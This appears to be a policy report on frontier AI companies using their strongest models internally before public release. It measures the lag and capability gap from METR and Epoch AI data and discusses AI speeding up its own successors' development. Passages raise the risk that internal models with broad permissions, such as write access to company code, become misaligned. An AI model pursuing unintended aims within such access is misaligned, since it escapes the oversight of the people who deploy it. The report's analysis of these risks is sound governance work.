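# Internal use of the most capable AI models ahead of public release

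## Iterative deployment, internal use and the argument at stake

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models use them in-house before they offer them to anyone else. Once a new model is ready, the company's engineers and researchers have it write code, run experiments and analyse results, and part of that work goes into building its successor. Customers and the public meanwhile use an older, weaker model. They may wait weeks or months for the newer one, and sometimes they never get it.

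By late 2026 this was normal at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof came from a research version of Claude that the public cannot use.

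Using the most capable models internally before releasing them is in tension with the best-known defence of public release, which is that society adapts to AI by encountering it in small steps. That defence depends on the public having access to the same technology as the companies.

### Internal use, limited release and public release

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be doing useful work, which excludes tools still in development. "Internal use" here means the same as "internal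 deployment".

Public release makes a model available to anyone who signs up or pays. Limited release falls between internal use and public release: the company gives the model to outside partners or customers it chooses. A government can influence that choice. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that security concerns had led the Trump administration to ask OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with each customer approved individually.

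In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly separated research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. Once outsiders have access, it guards against misuse (people using a model to do harm) and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) at scale.

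### From GPT-2 to a principle

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger models so that the developer and society can learn from each one before the next. OpenAI has been its most prominent advocate, and the idea goes back to how the company handled its language model GPT-2.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model could write a page of coherent text, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a much smaller version. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it added a plan for what it called staged release. It would publish a family of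 models gradually, giving people time to assess them, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage. Partners in AI and security would get the larger versions early.

OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. In August, four research institutions were studying the full model ahead of its release, and OpenAI wrote that their findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plans. Researchers at one of the four, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of text from each size of model. The scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. When OpenAI published the full model, it cited the small size of that last increase as a reason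 for doing so. But a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output, too little to rely on by itself. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI hid little in those nine months. Outsiders knew the size of the withheld model, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. GPT-2 was also far too weak to help anyone build GPT-3.

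By 2023 OpenAI had turned the method into a general principle. It argued that the world should move gradually towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. Releasing successively more powerful systems would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Society and AI could "co-evolve", and people could work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". The company wrote that most expert forecasts about AI had been wrong, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult. It therefore favoured a tight loop of releasing, learning and correcting, and wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

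In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a theoretical basis for iterative deployment by contrasting two views of how AGI might arrive. If it arrives as a sudden jump, today's systems are useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. If it is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second, and cited its withholding of GPT-2 as an example of its earlier thinking.

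Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, objected that this rewrote history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports him as saying that the staged release was fully consistent with iterative deployment, foreshadowed it, and was not based on a belief in sudden jumps. He feared that the new version put the burden of proof on anyone urging caution, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company stopped releasing models. The 2019 posts mostly support his account, since the reasons they give are about misuse and time for discussion. However, the full staged plan came three months after the decision to withhold the model, and MIT Technology Review described it that year as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

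OpenAI's chief executive restated the principle in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He wrote that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it, and that this takes time. Read literally, this standard is demanding, because society has had no chance to contend with a level of capability that exists only inside a company. Altman added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that there would be periods when the company had to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

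OpenAI's newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would require safeguards before each step up in capability. In the 2023 version, much of the learning came after a step, from watching how people used the model.

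OpenAI never promised to release everything. In 2023 it wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then change its plans significantly. In 2025 it listed possible alternatives, including limiting a model to trusted users or releasing technologies that the AI had developed "rather than the AI itself". Both have since happened in some form. The staggered release of GPT-5.6 limited access to the model, and an unreleased OpenAI model has helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, which outsiders can read although they can't use the model. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a more advanced model over safety concerns, a day before its developer conference, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

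### The five premises

OpenAI presents iterative deployment as a principle. To work as an argument that the public should accept, it needs five premises:

1. Use in the world teaches what tests cannot.
2. The released model is close to the strongest one in use.
3. Each step is small.
4. The stakes are low enough while people learn.
5. What people learn can still change what comes next.

OpenAI argues for premise 1 at length. In its 2025 statement, the company says that theory and laboratory experiments cannot anticipate every problem, so developers have to test systems in the real world. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. His objection is to the harm that could occur while companies learn from deployment, and it leaves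 open whether they could learn the same things another way. Internal use is one possible way, since a company's staff also do real work with the model. But OpenAI sorts the possible failures of AI into misuse, misalignment and disruption of society, and staff can tell a company much more about misalignment than about the other two. Staff are skilled people whom the developer knows and employs. They are not using the model to run scams, and a few thousand of them cannot show how it would affect schools or labour markets.

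Premise 2 gets no such defence. OpenAI assumes it when it writes of learning from "the current system", which implies that the public and the company use the same system. That was never quite true. Stix and colleagues note that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

The case for premise 3 is that lessons from one model carry over to the next only if the two are similar. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would follow this pattern, because some new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. GPT-2 came close to the ideal, because OpenAI could use the Cornell ratings to measure at least one effect of the last step.

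Premise 4 was easy to accept for a model that wrote doubtful news articles, but it becomes harder to accept as models improve. In 2026, Altman gave the example of a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. There might not be time to correct a mistake with such a model. OpenAI had already said in 2023 that it was becoming more cautious about releases as its systems approached AGI, which implies that the premise will not hold indefinitely.

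As for premise 5, learning is worth the risk only if somebody can act on the lessons. In August 2019 the full GPT-2 was finished but not yet public, and OpenAI could still have decided against releasing it. There has to be a similar decision point between one model and the next, with enough time before it to learn the lessons.

### How internal use differs from public use

Staff who use a model before its public release may be using something rather different from the public product, so internal use is not only a question of timing. The company may configure the model differently, give the model and its users different access, and use it for different work.

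Internal and public versions of a model can be configured differently. A public model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the company adds content filters and usage restrictions. Staff can work without some of these safeguards. Kwon and Casper give the example of "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies often use in research. There is a reasonable case for this, since the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers and safeguards can reduce performance. But it makes the public version's safety record weak evidence about the internal version, even when both come from the same underlying model.

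Inside a company, employees have more access to the model, and the model can have more access to the company's systems. Some employees can change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything a user types. Stix and colleagues give the example of Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whose system prompt at one point reportedly told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Outsiders noticed the instruction in Grok, which was a public product. A chatbot on a website cannot run code on its developer's servers, whereas an internal research system might read the company's private code, edit experimental code and launch training runs. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that there was no public evidence on the permissions of internal systems, so how much of this companies allowed was guesswork.

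The stakes are highest in the work that models do inside the company. Stix and colleagues describe uses ranging from answering an employee's questions, through taking over part of a task, to working independently on whole projects and making decisions along the way. The most consequential example is AI research and development (AI R&D), which creates new AI systems. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", and they cite Altman's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The public can ask Claude for help with programming but cannot have it work on Anthropic's next model. Kwon and Casper therefore describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, meaning that what a company does with its models in private helps determine which models the public gets later,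 and when.

Internal use therefore undermines premise 2 first. Once a company's staff use a clearly stronger model than the public has, the released model is no longer close to the strongest one in use, which weakens the other premises. People still learn from using the released model, but the company has already moved past it, and its staff may work with a different configuration. If the company goes through several internal models between releases, steps that look small to its staff can reach the public as one large jump. The stakes depend on the strongest model in use anywhere, so a harmless public chatbot does little to lower them if a more capable system has write access to the company's code. And if that system is already helping to build its successor, lessons from the public model may come too late to affect the successor's design.

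A defender could answer that internal use is a careful first step, since a small group of known people tries the model before millions of strangers get access, much as OpenAI's partners studied the full GPT-2. This is a fair answer for misuse but a weaker one for misalignment, because the in-house model may have more permissions and the company can keep its existence secret. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

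How much this weakens the defence depends on how far the public model lags behind the internal one. If the lag is a few weeks, most of what people learn from the public model would still apply to the internal one, and would arrive before the company finished the successor. Neither is likely if the lag is a full model generation.

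## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

The distance between a company's best internal model and its best public one can be measured in at least three ways. The lag is how long staff can use a model while the public cannot. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the company's best internal and public models on a given day. The compute gap is the difference in how much computing power staff and the public can use to run a model, and it can be large even when both have the same model.

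These measures can change independently. A company that releases every model after exactly two months has a constant lag, but its capability gap grows if progress speeds up. Even after a release, outsiders may be able to do less with a model than staff can. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post about what outside safety researchers can use, notes that outsiders may face high prices, usage limits and safeguards that do not apply to staff, and may be unable to train the model further for their own tasks.

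Premise 2 is that the released model is close in capability to the strongest one in use. Most of the public evidence is about timing, so testing the premise means first finding when models were used internally and when they were released, then working out how much capability improves between those dates.

### Dates of internal use and public release

For a handful of models, outsiders know enough to set the dates side by side.

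| Model | Earliest known internal use | Public release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Still unreleased in late June 2026 | More than four months |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | June 9, 2026; offline three days later, then restored | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Between September 2 and 5, 2026 | Unknown |
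| OpenAI's "next-generation" model | By September 8, 2026 | Unreleased on that date | Unknown |
| Research version of Claude | By November 2026 | Unreleased when its proof appeared | Unknown |

Stix and colleagues gave the six-month figure for GPT-4. The model's release date comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

The reported dates for Mythos Preview are consistent. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the summer of 2026, gives February 24 as the start of internal use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the model was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement, and six weeks from February 24 is April 7. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the announcement two months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which Epoch AI dates to February 5, and this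 also suggests early April. The announcement brought only a limited release, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, was released on June 9 and went offline three days later (Digital Applied, 2026). The US government had used export controls to force it off the market (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*), but it later came back. Digital Applied also lists Claude Mythos 5 as publicly released on June 9, but that is probably wrong. The law firm Steptoe calls Mythos the "restricted sibling" of Fable, and *Beware delaying public deployment* still counted Mythos as unreleased four months after February 24.

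Even in this well-documented case, the lag depends on what is measured, so a defender of the company and a critic could cite different figures and both be accurate. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it and for fifteen weeks before the public could use any model of its class. They had it for more than four months without the public getting Mythos itself.

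Only the end of Astra's period of internal use before release is known. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) describes the model as unreleased on September 2, with OpenAI reserving its most advanced hacking abilities for selected partners. By September 5, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, was writing about the period before general availability in the past tense. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces his post, which called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" during that time. OpenAI had clearly used the model long enough to notice a difference, but Sottiaux didn't say when that use began.

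The public caught up only briefly, if at all. On September 8, at most six days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and credited a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The hundreds of other mathematical solutions that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, fit the same pattern. For these models, a date of internal use is only the latest date that use could have begun, because staff had the model for at least as long as the work took, and perhaps much longer.

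All of these cases share a selection bias, because outsiders learn of an internal model when the company announces it, releases it or publishes something the model made. If staff used a model for three months and then replaced it with a better one, and the company never disclosed it, that model would not be in the table.

### The plot of public and internal models

The best evidence on the capability gap is a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The chart plots the AECI scores of Anthropic's public models and several internal ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes AECI as an internal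 version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The internal models run from an early version of Mythos Preview in late February 2026 to one labelled only "Model 4" in late September.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to calculate the gap for each day between those two points. The gap averages about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 after accounting for the period when Fable was offline. Another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

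That figure depends on how METR dated the internal models, which Brinton reports as "the date most Anthropic employees could use them". A month in which only a small team had a model does not count. This matters because the people with the earliest access may well be the ones building the next model. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that a company may limit internal use to a closed group of its own staff, and a model used only in this way would have no date under METR's definition.

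Other omissions may also make the gap look smaller than it was. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If Anthropic was using a stronger model that is missing from the chart, the true gap was wider.

Brinton's choice of period probably raises the average, because the calculation starts when Mythos arrived inside Anthropic and an unusually wide gap opened. Starting in the autumn of 2025 would probably give a lower figure. The chart also compares Anthropic's internal models only with its own public ones, although the public can buy models from other companies.

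Individual gaps also vary considerably around the 5-point average. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and notes that two internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public releases. They scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than those public models. dprkay interprets each pair as versions of the same underlying model. If so, the public sometimes received something very close to what staff had.

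### Turning points into months

Five points means little without a rate of progress. Over a short period in which progress is steady, the arithmetic is simple:

capability gap = rate of progress × lag

Epoch AI measured a different gap, between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. Since January 2026 the open models have trailed by 8 ECI points on average, or four months. That implies progress of 2 points a month, and at that rate a gap of 5 points is two and a half months of progress.

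One weakness of the calculation is that ECI and AECI are different scales, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other. Anthropic's scores also may not be directly comparable with those of other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

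Taking the rate from AECI itself avoids the change of scale. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 AECI points a year, or 2.4 a month, so five points comes to about two months. This is close to the answer from Epoch AI's figures. The agreement is reassuring but not strong evidence, because Epoch AI's rate is one average divided by another and varies with the period chosen. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's models gained 8.2 ECI points in eight and a half months, or about 1 point a month. At that rate, five points would be about five months of progress. The AECI rate is the better choice for Anthropic, since it comes from the same company and the same scale as the gap.

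If the scales are roughly comparable, Epoch AI's scores suggest that a 5-point gap is about the size of one large upgrade. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5, while Opus 4.7 scored only 0.9 points above Opus 4.6.

The formula also shows why a lag in months can be misleading. A lag of two and a half months produces a gap of 5 points if scores rise by 2 points a month, and 10 points if they rise by 4. At the faster pace, the company would have to halve the lag to keep the gap at 5. ECI scores rose by about 16 points in the 23 months between the release of GPT-4 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or 0.7 a month. If they rose at the same pace before GPT-4's release, its six-month lag produced a gap of roughly 4 points. Anthropic's average gap in 2026 was probably at least as wide, even though the lag was less than half as long.

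If progress keeps accelerating, a fixed lag between internal and public models matters more over time. *Model access for third-parties* cites a forecast of "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research. In that forecast, the best AI of June 2028 provides an uplift of 2.8, while AI three months older provides about 2. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, so the advantage insiders get from the same three-month lead grows from 1.4 times to more than 9 times. The forecast assumes rapid acceleration, and according to the post, its figures probably overstate the difference because outsiders do many kinds of work in which AI helps less than it does in software.

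A lag in months can also be measured in two ways, which can give quite different answers for the same model. One is the calendar wait, which was fifteen weeks for the first public model of the Mythos class. The other is how long public models would have taken to catch up at their earlier pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treats the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as more than eight months of normal progress. It converts the jump into a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate rises from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It is extrapolated from benchmark scores, without timing Mythos on tasks of that length. But it shows how a calendar wait of a few months can leave the public much further behind when the lag is measured by the earlier pace of progress.

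### The gap in computing power

These scores don't measure how much AI the companies and the public can each afford to run. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who put that difference at "like 10,000x" and concluded that the companies can do much more than the public even with the same AI.

Wildeford gave no calculation, and the ratio depends on who is being compared. OpenAI's published figures on its own researchers are more solid. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to Liberty. dprkay reads OpenAI's chart as showing $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile, about double the level five weeks earlier. Steptoe lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word).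 At that price, $600 buys 20 million tokens, far more text than anyone could read in a day, so most of it would have to go to AI agents working with little supervision.

The difference is greater still for the largest projects. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once on the Navier-Stokes problem. Liberty also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Boris Cherny had Claude rewrite a desktop application over more than two weeks, and estimated that it involved thousands of agents, perhaps tens of thousands.

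Unlike the capability gap, the compute gap can be closed with money. A large company can buy about as much of a public model as it wants, but a school, a small charity or a local newspaper cannot. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. The compute gap also limits what society learns from a release, because a person who tries a new model in a chat window sees what one copy can do in a few minutes, and may have little idea of what thousands of copies can do in a week. So the public can have a poor picture of a model's effects even when the released model is identical to the strongest one in use, as premise 2 requires.

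### What public models show on their own

Tracking only public models can give the wrong idea of the pace of progress as well as its level. Suppose a company's best internal model has the score C(t) at time t, and the public receives each level of capability L months later. The best public score is then C(t − L), which is the internal curve moved to the right. If L is constant, the public curve has the right shape, but outsiders see any acceleration L months after it happens. If L is growing, the public curve also rises too slowly. For instance, if the lag lengthens by one week every month, public scores rise at only about three-quarters of the company's actual pace.

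Anthropic's public models may have hidden an acceleration in AI progress in 2026. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at those models could see a single jump at Mythos, with progress equally fast before and after it. A single jump would leave the trend line higher but no steeper. The internal models on METR's chart make this reading much harder to defend, because the later ones keep rising faster than the old trend.

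The difference between a single jump and a steeper line matters for estimating how much time society has to adapt. A jump can be a one-off, perhaps the result of training a much larger model. A steeper line means that each month brings more change than a month did before.

Before METR's report, outsiders had less information to work from. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at evidence from the first months of 2026, such as revenue and staff surveys, and judged that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. That was a reasonable conclusion given what was known at the time.

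The evidence from the internal models is less conclusive than Mowshowitz suggests. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one fits the same points quite well. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large and that the apparent acceleration could be noise that happens to match what people expected. By Mowshowitz's account, adding the newer internal models raised Anthropic's previously published estimate of the speed-up only modestly, from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

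Telling a one-off jump from a change of slope is hard even with a longer record. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration across the industry using four measures. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration.

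### The case for a small gap

The public is probably not far behind most of the time. *Model access for third-parties* mainly warns about the future, and it concedes that the lag caused little trouble before Mythos, because successive models were so similar that using the older one for a few weeks was not much of a handicap. dprkay's comparison of two internal models with public releases supports this, since the gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points equal only about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

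There is also a commercial argument for releasing better models. A reader of *Model access for third-parties* asked how AI companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without doing so. Training is expensive, customers can switch to a rival, and a company that holds back its best product gives up sales. OpenAI's release of Astra and Anthropic's release of Fable fit this view.

Brinton's average also leaves out competitors, and including them could make the gap smaller. In late April 2026, Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest public Opus model, scored 2 ECI points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3 points below the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's margins of error are wide enough that these differences may not be real. If they are, the public could have closed 2 or 3 points of a 5-point gap by switching to OpenAI.

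When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, Mowshowitz, quoted by Steptoe, rated it well above GPT-5.5 but "still short of Mythos". Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since February. The mathematical results are even harder to reconcile with a small gap, because in September OpenAI described the model behind its Navier-Stokes solution as far more capable than the one it had released that week.

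Premise 2 therefore holds only some of the time. On average, the public was two to two and a half months behind Anthropic's staff, which is about one release, since Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came out 73 and 70 days apart. For some weeks the gap was much smaller, and lessons from the public model would have carried over well to the internal one. During the spring of 2026 the gap was much larger, and people learning about AI from Opus 4.6 or 4.7 were studying a clearly weaker kind of model than the one Anthropic was using.

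### Companies without a record

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's chart has no equivalent for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Liberty guesses that all three may have "pretty good" unreleased models. Epoch AI's records contain one concrete example, an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, dated May 8, 2026 and marked as unreleased, with no capability score. Meta's reported spending on Claude suggests that its internal models were not far enough ahead of public ones for its staff to do without Claude. This evidence is weak, since a company might buy Claude for routine programming and keep a better model for research.

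Even less is known about the Chinese companies' internal models. These companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which outsiders can examine in more detail than Claude or ChatGPT, but they could still be using better ones privately. Epoch AI's four-month figure would miss those, just as it misses the stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI, because it compares only public models. People who depend on open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models on sale, and those were another two months or so behind what Anthropic's employees were using.

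## How internal use speeds up the next model

While a new model is available only to a company's staff, some of them use it to build its successor. If the model helps much, the successor is ready sooner, and staff get it first too. Being ahead of the public with one model therefore helps the company get ahead with the next.

### The feedback loop

Much of the work of improving a model consists of small experiments. A researcher has an idea for a better way to train, and someone writes the code, tests it on a small model, and reads the results to decide what to try next. The few ideas that survive go into a full training run, which takes far more computing power. A capable model can write the code, launch and watch the experiments, and sort through the results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments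 because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more ideas.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding has changed inside the company. Until 2023, people wrote the code themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage on the timeline, dated "20XX?", is a model that builds and trains its own successor. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for that stage, which it says it has not reached. In this report, the term covers the whole process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors.

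If the next model would take W months of work without AI, and the current internal model multiplies the staff's speed by s, the next model takes W / s months. When W is 12 and s is 1.5, that is eight months. If W stays at 12 and the next two models raise s to 2 and then 3, their successors take six months and four months. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so W grows, and if it grows as fast as s, the wait never gets shorter. Part of W is also time spent waiting for a training run to finish, which faster coding does not shorten.

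When a company takes less time to build a new model than to release the previous one, it is using the new model internally before the public has the previous one. OpenAI seems to have reached that point by September 2026, when it published the Navier-Stokes solution within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra. The solution came from a model much more capable than Astra. A waiting period would interrupt the loop by barring a new model, for a fixed time, from helping to build more capable ones.

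This matters for premise 3, that each step is small, because the size of a public step is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between releases. Anthropic's recent pace is about 29 AECI points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, as METR estimates, the earlier pace was about 15. With a release roughly every ten weeks, as with its recent Opus models, an average step is about 3 points at the old pace and nearly 6 at the new one. Releasing a model every five weeks would keep the steps at about 3 points, but schools, regulators and everyone else would have half as long to learn from each model.

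### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the AI companies. METR's assessment was a rare outside look. According to Bot Mutiny, METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

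METR called its access "unprecedented" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It included measurements from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, Brinsa notes, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance.

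Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but ignores the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is assumed to be distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, the improvement from one public release to the next would hardly have grown.

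When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks, in which case its rivals' models are a poor basis for comparison.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of short posts begun in 2024 and updated after METR's report, suggests a third explanation. Anthropic's progress may have sped up because large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning took effect there later than at OpenAI. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled, and the change is visible even in its public models. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration,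 since the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic's similar acceleration may not be due to them either.

This is a good objection, and it would help explain the 1.4, because METR's baseline period includes the months when OpenAI was already speeding up. It also fits the dates, since Anthropic's progress began to accelerate in October 2025, four months before its staff got Mythos Preview, so Mythos cannot have started the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but its claim is about what keeps progress fast now. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old pace.

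METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, according to Brinsa, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers cannot check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. It had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need that information to decide between METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's, because rising benchmark scores are evidence of speed but can't identify its cause. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible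 interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The commercial reason for secrecy is real, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgment, which METR regretted.

There are reasons both to trust and to doubt METR's result. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. But METR's staff do not seem to have set out to find this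 result. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The companies' own figures

Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. The share passed 90% in September, according to the company's securities filing, which Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The average engineer was shipping eight times as much code in the second quarter as in earlier years. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

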